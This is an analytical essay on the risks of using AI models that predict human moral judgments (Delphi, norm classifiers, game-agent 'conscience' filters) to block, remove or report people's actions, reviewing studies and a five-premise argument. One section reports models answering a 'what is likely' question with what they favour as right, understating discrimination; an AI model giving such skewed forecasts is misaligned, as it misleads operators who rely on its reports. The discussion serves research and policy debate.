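# Risks of using models that predict moral judgments to enforce norms

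## From predicting moral judgments to enforcing them

A moral prediction model is an AI model trained or prompted to predict how a group of people would judge an act. Suppose a social media company runs one on every message its users post, and deletes a message that the model predicts 70% of respondents would call unacceptable. A survey could confirm or refute that prediction about opinion, but deleting the message is a use of power over the person who wrote it and needs a different kind of justification. Many of the risks of using these models to enforce norms come from moving from prediction to enforcement, which an operator can do without noticing how much it assumes.

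To build such a model, researchers usually take an existing language model and train it further on pairs of a situation and a human judgment, as *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) describes. In *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 292,000 short rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am, and trained models to produce similar rules for new situations. Delphi, a system from 2021, answers a one-sentence description of an act with a verdict such as "rude" or "wrong". Other models give an act a number, called its acceptability score. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) tested how closely language models could match the average survey answer in 55 countries on 19 topics such as divorce, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to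 1 (always justifiable). The score may be an expected average rating, as in that study, or the expected share of people who disapprove, in which case a higher score means the act is less acceptable.

An enforcement controller is a system whose output directly blocks, removes, penalises or reports what a person or a program does. The platform in the example has one, because no human reviews the message between the prediction and the deletion. The system deletes a message when its score is above a set threshold. The message in the example is deleted if the threshold is 60% disapproval but stays up if it is 75%, even if people's opinions of it are the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, describe the same arrangement for systems built on human labels, where a low enough threshold means that a few labellers can cause an item to be classed as a violation.

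Enforcement takes several forms. Blocking stops an act before it happens, for example by preventing a message from appearing or a software agent's payment from going through. Removal undoes the act afterwards. A penalty disadvantages the person, for instance through lost reach, a suspended account or a fine. A report refers the case to someone who can act on it, such as an employer or the police. Any disadvantage imposed on someone for breaking a norm is a sanction. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) lists sanctions ranging from gossip and criticism to ostracism and formal punishment. Coercion means making people comply by force, by threat of a sanction or by removing the option not to comply. Blocking can therefore coerce without punishing anyone, and a report may have no effect on its subject until the recipient acts.

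Repurposing means using a model built to describe judgments in a system that acts on them. Some builders have tried to prevent this. In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 155,000 norms about who may do what in which setting. They warned against using the norms for prescriptive advice and required users of the data to confirm that they understood this. Ramezani and Xu, however, name content moderation among the applications of knowledge about moral norms.

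Neuman and Cohen (2023), in *AI for identifying social norm violation*, went part of the way from description to enforcement. They used a ready-made text classifier to score thousands of short accounts of everyday situations against opposed words such as "polite" and "impolite", then subtracted one score from the other. A result below zero pointed to a norm violation. They checked the results against emotion labels, counting accounts labelled with guilt, shame or embarrassment as violations and those labelled with pride or gratitude as norm-following. They had in mind uses such as digital interpreters for cross-cultural conversations, and the study did not act on the classifier's results. But the output is already a judgment on a specific case, so an operator would only have to connect it to a delete function to enforce norms with it.

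### Four meanings of "descriptive"

Builders of moral prediction models often call their work descriptive rather than prescriptive. "Descriptive" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

Descriptive ethics studies what people believe about right and wrong, such as whether they think the insult is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes between two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, the word refers to codes of conduct that a group puts forward or a person accepts, and in the normative sense, to a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. A survey on whether divorce is justifiable belongs to descriptive ethics because it establishes what the respondents think, not whether they are right.

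Descriptive norms concern what people commonly do, which here means whether they commonly post such insults. They may well do so while disapproving of them. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a paper on littering, distinguished descriptive norms from injunctive norms, which concern what most others approve or disapprove of, and argued that the two can conflict. For example, the people surveyed for *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) expected observers to gossip about a norm violation but thought that they should not.

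The difference between judging that people should report a crime and predicting that they will matters for systems that can file reports. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six language models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness was to the culprit. When asked whether reporting was right, every model had a median "yes" rate above 90%. The rate was much lower when the models were asked whether people do report, and it fell as the relationship grew closer. One model answered that reporting a best friend's burglary is right but that people don't do it. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers close to their judgments of what is right. An assistant that acted on those answers would report considerably more often than it predicts people would.

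"Descriptive" can also refer to factual labels, which record the features present in an item. Does the message contain an insult? Balagopalan and colleagues use the word this way. In one of their experiments, built around an invented pet code for an apartment building, labellers in the "descriptive" condition said whether a dog in a photograph had certain features, such as being large, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code mechanically, counting a dog as a violation if any listed feature was present. (People asked directly whether the dog breaks the code answer differently, which becomes important when the question is punishment.)

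The last meaning concerns annotation. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation descriptive when it records the annotators' own beliefs, and prescriptive when annotators apply a single belief set out in guidelines. They gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. They agreed 74% of the time, which is barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A group with detailed guidelines on hate speech reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. A control group with only a short definition did no better than the first group. Röttger and colleagues think both methods have their uses, but that a company applying a content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

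Even single datasets mix these meanings. Forbes and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics and call the blender rule a "descriptive cultural norm", though it describes disapproval of running a blender at dawn, not how many people do it. In NORMBANK, the label "unexpected" covers both behaviour that is forbidden or taboo and behaviour that is merely very improbable. This is workable for recording social expectations, but a controller that blocked everything labelled "unexpected" would block behaviour that is only unusual as well as behaviour that is forbidden or taboo.

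### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40; Standard Ebooks edition), David Hume complained that writers on morality move suddenly from what is the case to what ought to be, without explaining how the new relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". On the dominant twentieth-century reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, he meant that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters take him to make a narrower claim, that people could not first acquire moral ideas without feelings of approval and disapproval, but that once they have those ideas, they may draw moral conclusions from facts about what observers feel. This second reading gives moral prediction more support, since the models predict roughly what observers would feel. It still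 supports at most the conclusion that an act is bad, and that it should be deleted is a further claim. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the stricter reading to AI systems that learn values from human choices. Inferring what ought to be done from those choices requires a normative bridge premise, which more data cannot supply. The same recorded choice might express a deep commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding of the options.

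*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that a system that gives moral judgments is already prescribing, whatever its makers call it. The paper accepts that a good model would return roughly the same distribution of judgments as a poll of its source population. Its argument seems right for a system that prints "it's wrong", but less clearly right for one that prints "70% of respondents would call this wrong", which is a report and can be checked as one. The dispute matters much less once a controller deletes a message based on the model's output, because a deletion doesn't report anything.

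### The inference in five premises

None of this shows that the platform was wrong to delete the message. It shows that the 70% cannot justify the deletion alone. With the missing steps written in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The score correctly reports what a population judges: about 70% of the relevant people really would call the message unacceptable.
2. People who judge an act wrong also think that it should be sanctioned.
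3. A widely supported sanction is justified.
4. This operator is entitled to apply it.
5. Turning scores into actions stays reliable once the system is in force.

Therefore the platform may delete the message.

Testing the premise about the score requires a definite population and question, since "respondents" might be the platform's users, the citizens of one country or a few hundred crowd workers. Where the score is wrong, the controller can produce false positives by treating acts as violations when the relevant human standard would not.

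Premise 2 is easy to overlook because many people take "wrong" and "should not be allowed" to mean nearly the same thing. Some theories do link the two. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, for example, defines a normative action as one that a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support. One can ask people who call a particular message unacceptable whether they also want it removed.

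The third premise moves from positive morality, the moral views a society holds, to critical morality, the principles used to assess those views and the institutions built on them. The judge Patrick Devlin and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart debated a version of this step in the 1950s and 1960s. The fourth premise concerns legitimate authority, the right to make and enforce decisions for others, as distinct from the power to do so. For example, a neighbour and a court might agree that a noisy party deserves a fine, but only the court has the right to issue one.

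Premise 5 is needed because using a model for enforcement changes the behavior the model measures. People who know a system is scoring their messages may reword them, and later data will come from a platform the system has already shaped. A model that passed every test before deployment could therefore still fail in use.

Three of these premises are factual, so studies can provide evidence about them: that the score is accurate, that disapproval carries support for a sanction, and that the system stays reliable. The claims about justification and entitlement are normative, and better prediction does not help establish them. An operator might try to establish both through consent. For example, a platform could publish a rule against whatever most of its users find unacceptable and have people agree to it when they join. The argument would then depend on how real the consent was. Enforcement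 can also be right even where the inference fails. If the deleted message was a credible threat, the platform would have had a reason to remove it even if most people polled had found it acceptable.

### The case for repurposing

A defender of these systems can argue that somebody will moderate the platform anyway, and that a prediction of what people would say is a better guide than the staff's own judgment, a company rulebook, or nothing. This argument doesn't require majorities to always be right about morality.

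The most obvious reason to use models for enforcement is volume. Reviewers cannot read every message on a large platform, and a small forum may have no reviewers. Balagopalan and colleagues criticise how such systems get their training data, but they first grant that a well-designed system could reduce backlogs, make decisions cheaper, widen access to neutral adjudication, and avoid the human failure to ignore irrelevant facts.

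Their point about irrelevant facts is partly about consistency, and on this the experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports the defender. When people went by their own feelings, pairs of them disagreed about roughly a quarter of the posts. On a platform run that way, whether a borderline post survives depends on which moderator opens it. A model that predicts how the whole group would split can give the same post the same score every time, so that people who post the same thing are treated alike. Detailed guidelines also increased agreement, but somebody has to write them, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this means choosing one belief to encode, at some risk to people whose views differ. Facebook's moderators were working from 300 pages of guidelines when a whistleblower leaked them in 2021.

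Delphi's developers also preferred to build up from ordinary people's judgments, because they considered it "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply theoretical guidelines to complicated real situations. Talat and colleagues quote this passage in order to dispute it. Applied to enforcement, the developers' reasoning suggests that designers should decide as little as possible. They would still have to choose a population, a question and a threshold. An operator could publish those choices on half a page, and an outsider who doubted the 70% figure could check it by asking people.

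Public opinion also changes over time and varies from place to place. In the survey data that Ramezani and Xu use, countries differ widely on casual sex and much less on violence against other people. A central rulebook tends to impose one answer everywhere, whereas an operator could retrain a prediction model on new surveys, or fit it to the place where a message will be read or to the people it is aimed at. Researchers have asked women journalists to label harassment directed at them, and others have built models that predict how a jury with a chosen make-up would judge content. A platform that combined these methods could let the likely targets of abuse set the standard for it, without asking them to read every abusive message.

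## What a moral prediction model measures

The case for deleting the message depends first on the claim that about 70% of the relevant people would call it unacceptable. An accuracy figure alone can't establish this. We also need to know whose answers the model had to match, which question those people answered, and whether the test compared verdicts or percentages. Delphi is a useful first example because its developers published its data and test results in detail, and because much of the later argument about moral prediction is about Delphi.

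### Building Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built, and largely the same team published a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. The developers started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 further trained on common-sense questions. Moral verdicts often depend on common-sense knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a live socket is dangerous can't see what is wrong with asking a child to touch one with a coin. The developers then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. Given a description of an act, the resulting model returns one of three classes, positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the person), along with a short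 phrase such as "it's rude". Given a moral statement, it can also output agreement or disagreement.

About 1.45 million of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items come from SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101, a dataset by Forbes and colleagues that contains only 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues expanded it with templates and by reversing rules, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" produced a second item, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", labeled false. They used the same method to expand a smaller source, Moral Stories, which supplies 144,000 items. In one example, a man named Mike hits the bags at a boxing gym. His case appears six times, as a statement and as a question, with and without the failed test that upset him and his wish to let off steam, always with the same verdict. This repetition helps a model handle different wordings but adds no new opinions. The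 rest of the Norm Bank consists of about 28,000 items based on social media posts that annotators had checked for offensiveness, 28,000 comparisons between pairs of acts, and 21,000 items from the ETHICS benchmark, whose makers deliberately left out divisive cases.

Crowd workers supplied the judgments. They were mostly educated, white and American in the source datasets that report demographics. Many of the situations came from Reddit, particularly a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and some came from an advice column.

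Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, took their philosophical rationale from John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". A philosopher would put many moral cases to many people and look for the pattern in their answers, which would reveal the values behind them. Rawls never carried this out. The developers present Delphi as a large-scale version of it, and give two reasons for preferring it to a list of principles. AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules when the rules conflict, as when a lie would spare someone's feelings, and learning from a crowd leaves less room for the researchers' own values. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to overrule common opinion where that opinion is prejudiced, and the developers came to rely on this correction.

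### What 92.8% agreement showed

In its best-known result, Delphi agreed with crowd workers on 92.8% of new examples. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 60.2% without worked examples, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5%. These figures are dated, but how the developers arrived at 92.8% still matters because other systems' scores are easy to misread in the same way.

The figure matches the average of two scores that Jiang and colleagues report, 91.2% for verdicts on acts and 94.3% for agreeing or disagreeing with statements. For both, three crowd workers voted on whether each answer in a sample was plausible. People can find a verdict plausible even if they would have given a different one. When Delphi had to choose among three classes, it matched the original label 80.4% of the time, against 40.6% for always guessing the most common class. Counting "positive" and "discretionary" as one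 class raises the score to 93.5%, which is the most relevant number for a controller that acts only on negative verdicts. But none of these tests measured whether Delphi could predict what share of people would disapprove, so even a perfect score would not have supported a claim about 70% of people.

The results are also weak evidence about the judgments of people unlike the annotators. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires. Its answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and least to loyalty to one's group, which resembles the pattern among younger and more liberal Americans. The method was awkward because in early trials Delphi agreed with every statement in part of one questionnaire, so the researchers had to distinguish between values by testing how firmly it rejected softened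 opposites, such as being "rarely proud" of one's country's history. Still, *NLPositionality* (2023) found a similar skew in datasets and models for social acceptability and hate speech, which agree best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India "normal", though many people there consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their model for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to get 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted each one the model disagreed with as a failure. They report failures on 1.3% of the statements overall, about 6% for economic groups such as poor or homeless people, and none for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said "should have" instead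 of "have", failures fell to 0.2%. The researchers take this to suggest that the model had learned people's aspirations against prejudice. But the drop may be partly due to the original wording, because a reader could take "people from North Korea have the right to own property" as a claim about North Korean law and deny it without any prejudice against North Koreans.

On either reading, the probe does not test premise 1. The researchers assumed that everyone has every right on the list, rather than asking the crowd workers. If most of the workers had denied some right to homeless people, the probe would have counted a correct prediction of their view as a failure. Premise 1 is about positive morality, but the probe compares Delphi's answers with critical morality, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

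### How well newer models predict average opinion

Models from 2025 predict average opinion about everyday manners very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church service, to make 555 scenarios. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Then they asked four language models to estimate the average American rating of every scenario.

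GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average human ratings (an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The R² was 0.91 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the four models. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and the human averages were themselves uncertain by about 0.3. Its estimates were closer to the group averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, to match the scale people had used, GPT-4.5 was still closer than 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro than 98.7%, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

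The comparison with individuals is less impressive than it sounds, because the models estimated the average rating while the people gave their own. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus, but knows that most people do, counts as inaccurate without having made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is mostly an estimate of a shared standard. That is believable for belching at a family dinner, but less so for an insult in a political argument, where people know that others disagree with them. A fairer comparison would ask people to predict the average too, and the researchers suggest running one. The result is still relevant to the defender's case for repurposing, because a moderator who goes by personal feeling will usually end up further from the average view than these models do.

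One of the largest errors was for reading in church, which GPT-4.5 predicted would be rated 2.73 when the actual average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb a service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. If so, the model was mostly wrong about which act people had in mind, rather than about how Americans judge it. A controller that blocked everything with a predicted rating below 3 would stop a congregation from reading hymns, and its operator could not foresee this from the average error of 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 made a larger error, of 5.74 points, on reading in class.

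A second model would sometimes catch such errors, since GPT-5 rated reading in church too high. But the errors of every pair of models correlated positively, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.60. All four models rated mumbling at the movies more than two points too low, perhaps because "mumbling" sounds bad in general, even though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. If an operator checks a message with several models and they agree, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

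### What a score of 0.6 can mean

Even an accurate score needs interpreting. Suppose a model gives the platform's message a disapproval score of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least three situations would produce that number:

- The words are ambiguous. If they are an insult, everyone will disapprove, and if they are a joke between friends, nobody will. The model puts the chance of an insult at 60%.
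- The meaning is clear, but people disagree about it. 60% of them disapprove completely and 40% don't mind at all.
- Everyone finds the message slightly unpleasant, and each person would put their own disapproval at 0.6.

If *D* is the disapproval of a randomly chosen person, the score is its expected value, E[*D*]. This is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for both the ambiguous message and the divisive one, and it is also 0.6 for the mildly unpleasant one. Two people would always agree about the ambiguous message once they knew what it meant, but they would disagree about the divisive message 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The sensible response also differs. The operator could resolve the ambiguity by looking at the rest of the conversation, but more context would not settle the disagreement. A message that everybody mildly dislikes hardly seems to call for deletion.

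The usual way of training these models mixes ambiguity with disagreement. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes the likely procedure for Delphi. The data are pairs of a situation *s* and a judgment *j*, and training minimizes the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all pairs, where *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability the model gives to judgment *j* in situation *s*. If many people have judged each situation, the best the model can do is match the share of people who gave each judgment. If there is only one judgment per situation, the probability also reflects whatever the model cannot work out from the description. To report ambiguity and disagreement separately, a developer has to collect several judgments of the same act.

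Even when the meaning of the act is clear, an average rating doesn't show how much people disagree. On Strimling and colleagues' scale, a mean of 4.5 could come from a population that is indifferent or from one split evenly between 0 and 9. The mean also doesn't show who holds which view, which matters if most of the people who object to a message belong to the group it insults.

A negative verdict can also leave out what kind of fault people see. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, and answered "you shouldn't" both for a Mormon drinking coffee and for a pregnant woman doing so. The Mormon case concerns a religious rule, while the other two concern health. The developers deliberately included all sorts of social judgments, citing psychologists who deny that there is a coherent line between moral and merely conventional norms.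 Even if those psychologists are right, a controller that penalises whatever the model labels "bad" would penalise people for being careless about their own allergies.

### How stable people's answers are

A model trained on one round of answers can only be as reliable as those answers, and researchers usually ask each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated some of the choices in every session, changing the order of the patients and their details. When more than 90% of participants agreed on a choice, individuals rarely changed their answers. In the larger of the paper's two studies, with 82 people, they gave their usual answer to such choices at least 99% of the time. On controversial choices they departed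 from it about 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. An earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8–20% of people reversed their judgments on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 participants, found similar rates. People changed their answer to the same choice 6–20% of the time over three to five sessions, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained to predict the participants' choices had error rates 5–16% higher for people with unstable answers, and these errors grew over time. Participants seemed to change their answers for different reasons. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others varied without any clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Keswani and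 colleagues think that a model should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but it is often impossible to tell which is which from the choices alone.

Judging rude messages is very different from allocating kidneys, so these percentages may not apply to it. Boerstler and colleagues also looked only at individuals, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out across a population. Suppose 70% of users have a settled objection to a message, 30% have none, and everyone gives the opposite of their settled answer 15% of the time. A single poll would find 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64% disapproval. Random changes like these pull every majority towards 50%, so a platform with a threshold of 65% would keep a message that it would have deleted based on users' settled views. The kidney studies suggest that this hardly matters for messages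 that nearly everyone condemns.

### Is a predicted judgment already a prescription?

Talat and colleagues describe models of this kind as "unsafe at any accuracy" because they consider the task itself confused, so better data would not resolve their objection.

They say that such a model prescribes because calling an act wrong ranks it below the alternatives. If the makers aimed to describe opinion, they would justify their method by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and experiments, and would have no use for what the Delphi team called a "moral textbook". Talat and colleagues had noticed that the first paper on Delphi printed in bold the outputs that three of its authors considered approximately correct. That checks the model against the researchers' own views, whereas a descriptive project would check it against a poll. Conflicting judgments cause a related problem, because disagreement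 that would be a finding in a survey becomes a contradiction in a system that tells people what is right.

The other half of the critique concerns averages. When visitors at a fair guess the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses can land close to the truth, because the ox has a weight. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no comparable answer for the average to approach. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on those people's judgments could inherit the hostility. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because some people disagreed with the majority and argued with it. A model that converts current opinion into verdicts appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or answer back, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy". (Who is accountable for such a verdict is a further question,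 about authority.)

Jiang and colleagues reply that their aim is descriptive. They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular participants thought, without endorsing it, and they say Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They accept that crowds share prejudices. Their remedy is Rawls's later method of working "from both ends", in which principles correct people's judgments.

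The developers tried this in two ways. For Delphi+, they collected about 78,000 questions that the public had typed into the online demo, most of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid at least three people per question to correct the model's answers. After retraining, failures on the human-rights probe fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi-Hybrid adds explicit rules to help with questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, on which Delphi could make mistakes that people rarely make. It breaks a description into parts, rephrases it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It then adds verdicts derived from ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and marks which verdicts contradict each other. A search procedure removes the contradictions by dropping as few verdicts as possible, giving extra weight to Delphi's verdicts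 on the whole act, and the system takes the majority of the remaining verdicts as its answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult questions from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

Both sides seem partly right. The criticism that a model prescribes morality applies more to Delphi's "it's wrong" than to a forecast of how many people would disapprove. The point about averages is an objection to premise 3, that wide support is a justification, but not to premise 1, which is only about what people think.

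Adding principles is a reasonable way to make a model less prejudiced, but it also changes what the output measures, which the developers do not discuss. Nearly everyone agrees with the rule in the genocide questions, so the rules brought the hybrid closer to popular opinion there, as measured by the majority view of five annotators. Where popular opinion is itself prejudiced, a principle that overrides it makes the prediction less accurate. An operator can either use an uncorrected model and report honestly what a prejudiced majority thinks, or use a corrected one and stop claiming that the score shows what people think.

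LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics* that even a better test could not show that the corrected model gives the morally right answers. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a dataset, so it needs correct answers to compare them with. Researchers have often taken these from moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. But philosophers invented the dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions, not to supply correct answers. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, while a utilitarian would do both. Scoring one of these answers as correct assumes that there are objective moral facts and that the testers know them. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead, which forces people to say whose values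 they mean.

This conclusion may be too strong if it rules out every test with moral content. The human-rights probe is useful because its designers named the standard they were applying, so someone who rejects the Declaration can disregard the result. The argument does rule out presenting agreement with annotators as a measure of moral correctness. Predictions of opinion don't have this problem, since a poll can supply the correct answer, but a vendor who advertises "93% accuracy" on moral questions has shown only that the model agrees with certain people.

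### Keeping "likely" apart from "should"

Another risk to premise 1 is that an operator asks a model what people think and gets an answer shaped by what the model was trained to favour as right. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. They wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, customer service, criminal justice and content moderation. Each involved two people with identical qualifications who differed in characteristics such as race, gender or class. Six language models answered a descriptive version of each scenario, about what was likely to happen (for example, which candidate an employer would probably pick), and a normative version, about what should happen.

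The researchers treated equal treatment as the right answer to the normative question, because the two people differed only in demographics. For the descriptive question, they reasoned that a model might properly predict unequal treatment, given the evidence of discrimination. Their main measure is the share of "equal" answers to the normative question minus the share of "equal" answers to the descriptive one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "equal" to 79% of the normative questions and about 24% of the descriptive ones, a separation of +0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, meaning it predicted equal outcomes more often than it recommended them. When the two people differed in race, it predicted unequal treatment only 2% of the time.

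If employers and landlords do discriminate, a model that nearly always forecasts equal treatment underestimates discrimination. The same tendency in a moral prediction model would understate how many people hold prejudiced views, or overstate how many object to them. However, Bhargava and colleagues did not score whether any prediction was correct, and declining to predict discrimination may sometimes be reasonable caution.

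The scores also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In hiring and housing, the normative question included an instruction to pick one person, which discouraged "equal" answers. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02. In a simplified version of the test, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" moved a model's average by up to 0.46 and changed the ranking, though it never changed the sign of an average. When forced to choose, all six models favoured whichever person came first in the text. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that distinguishes the two questions under one prompt will do so under another.

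The scenarios involve deciding who gets a job or a flat, not predicting how many people would condemn a message, so they are only indirect evidence about moral prediction. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found that models did distinguish between whether people should report a friend's crime and whether they would. Strimling and colleagues got their accurate estimates with a prompt that named the population, the scale and the average they wanted. A platform that asks only "is this message acceptable?" has not specified whether it wants a forecast of people's judgments or the model's own verdict, and it may not be able to tell from the answer which one it received.

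## How a prediction becomes an enforced decision

A score affects no one until somebody connects it to an action. Premise 5 is that this connection stays reliable once the system is in use, and researchers can test part of that without settling any moral question. They have mostly done so in text-based games, where they can count every violation and a wrongly blocked move hurts nobody.

### An artificial conscience for game agents

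In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) turned 25 text adventures from the 1980s into a test environment called Jiminy Cricket. The player types commands such as "open window" and reads what happens next. Over six months, a team of students went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled each morally significant event as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. Lying has a severity of 1, theft 2 and killing a person 3. The games often reward bad behaviour. On expert-written routes for reaching the maximum score quickly, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral.

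The agent in these experiments learns by trial and error which commands earn points. For each command *a* in a situation *c*, it estimates a value *Q*(*c*, *a*), roughly the points it can expect from then on if it types that command, and it tends to choose commands with high values. The researchers added a classifier, a language model trained on everyday moral judgments from the ETHICS benchmark, which rates sentences such as "I steal the lamp" for immorality. They then gave the agent adjusted values:

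*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − *γ* · 1[*f*(*a*) > *τ*]

Here *f*(*a*) is the immorality score and *τ* is the threshold. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the penalty *γ* to 10, large enough to effectively ban any command that scores above the threshold. The classifier's output therefore directly blocked actions, making the system an enforcement controller.

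With the classifier in place, the average immorality of a playthrough (the summed severity of the harm done to others) fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. Hendrycks and colleagues give the drop as 64% in their text, but that doesn't match their table. The agent's progress hardly changed, going from 3.68% to 3.64% of the available score.

The most informative comparison kept the penalty the same but replaced the classifier with an oracle that reads the labels in the game, so it is always right by the annotators' standard. Immorality fell to 0.13, and progress was 3.52%. Blocking worked almost perfectly when the scores were right, and nearly all of the immorality that remained under the classifier was due to its mistakes. The classifier achieved about 41% of the oracle's reduction. Its accuracy on a hard ETHICS test set was only 63.4%, and its input was the command without the situation, so "I open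 the window" got the same score in the agent's own house as in a stranger's. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, and a current one would probably close much of the gap with the oracle.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried penalising bad acts afterwards instead of blocking them, by subtracting half a point from the agent's reward each time. This was less effective, with immorality at 2.15 using the classifier and 1.26 even using the oracle. However, a penalty can be applied after an act's consequences are known. In another variant, the researchers dropped the threshold and made the penalty proportional to the score, which raised immorality to 2.42 and lowered the agent's success to 3.08%. A threshold removes the small differences between the scores of harmless commands, which are mostly noise. It also removes large differences above the line, so a score of 0.40 brings the same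 ban as a score of 0.99.

Even the oracle's 0.13 has a limitation, because the annotators labelled an act immoral if it was bad in one respect, even if something else might justify it. A controller that enforced these labels perfectly would therefore block every break-in, including justified ones. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 preceding turns. The workers agreed with the labels about whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time, and matched the full label, including its severity and whom the act affected, 24% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their labels don't represent absolute or unchanging moral judgments, and they "strongly discourage" using the annotation framework in deployment.

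### Later uses of the method

Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi to keep harmful commands out of the options an agent chooses from. Delphi rated commands that people had typed in other games, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on these examples to suggest commands, giving less weight to examples that Delphi rated as more likely to be bad. The agent could choose only from the smaller model's suggestions. Its harm score was 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the Jiminy Cricket method, and it got further in the games. Harm per percentage point of progress fell by 25%. With an oracle added, the harm score was 0.45, so prediction errors again accounted for most of the remaining harm. The researchers warn that agents trained this way cannot be used to judge whether what real people do is acceptable.

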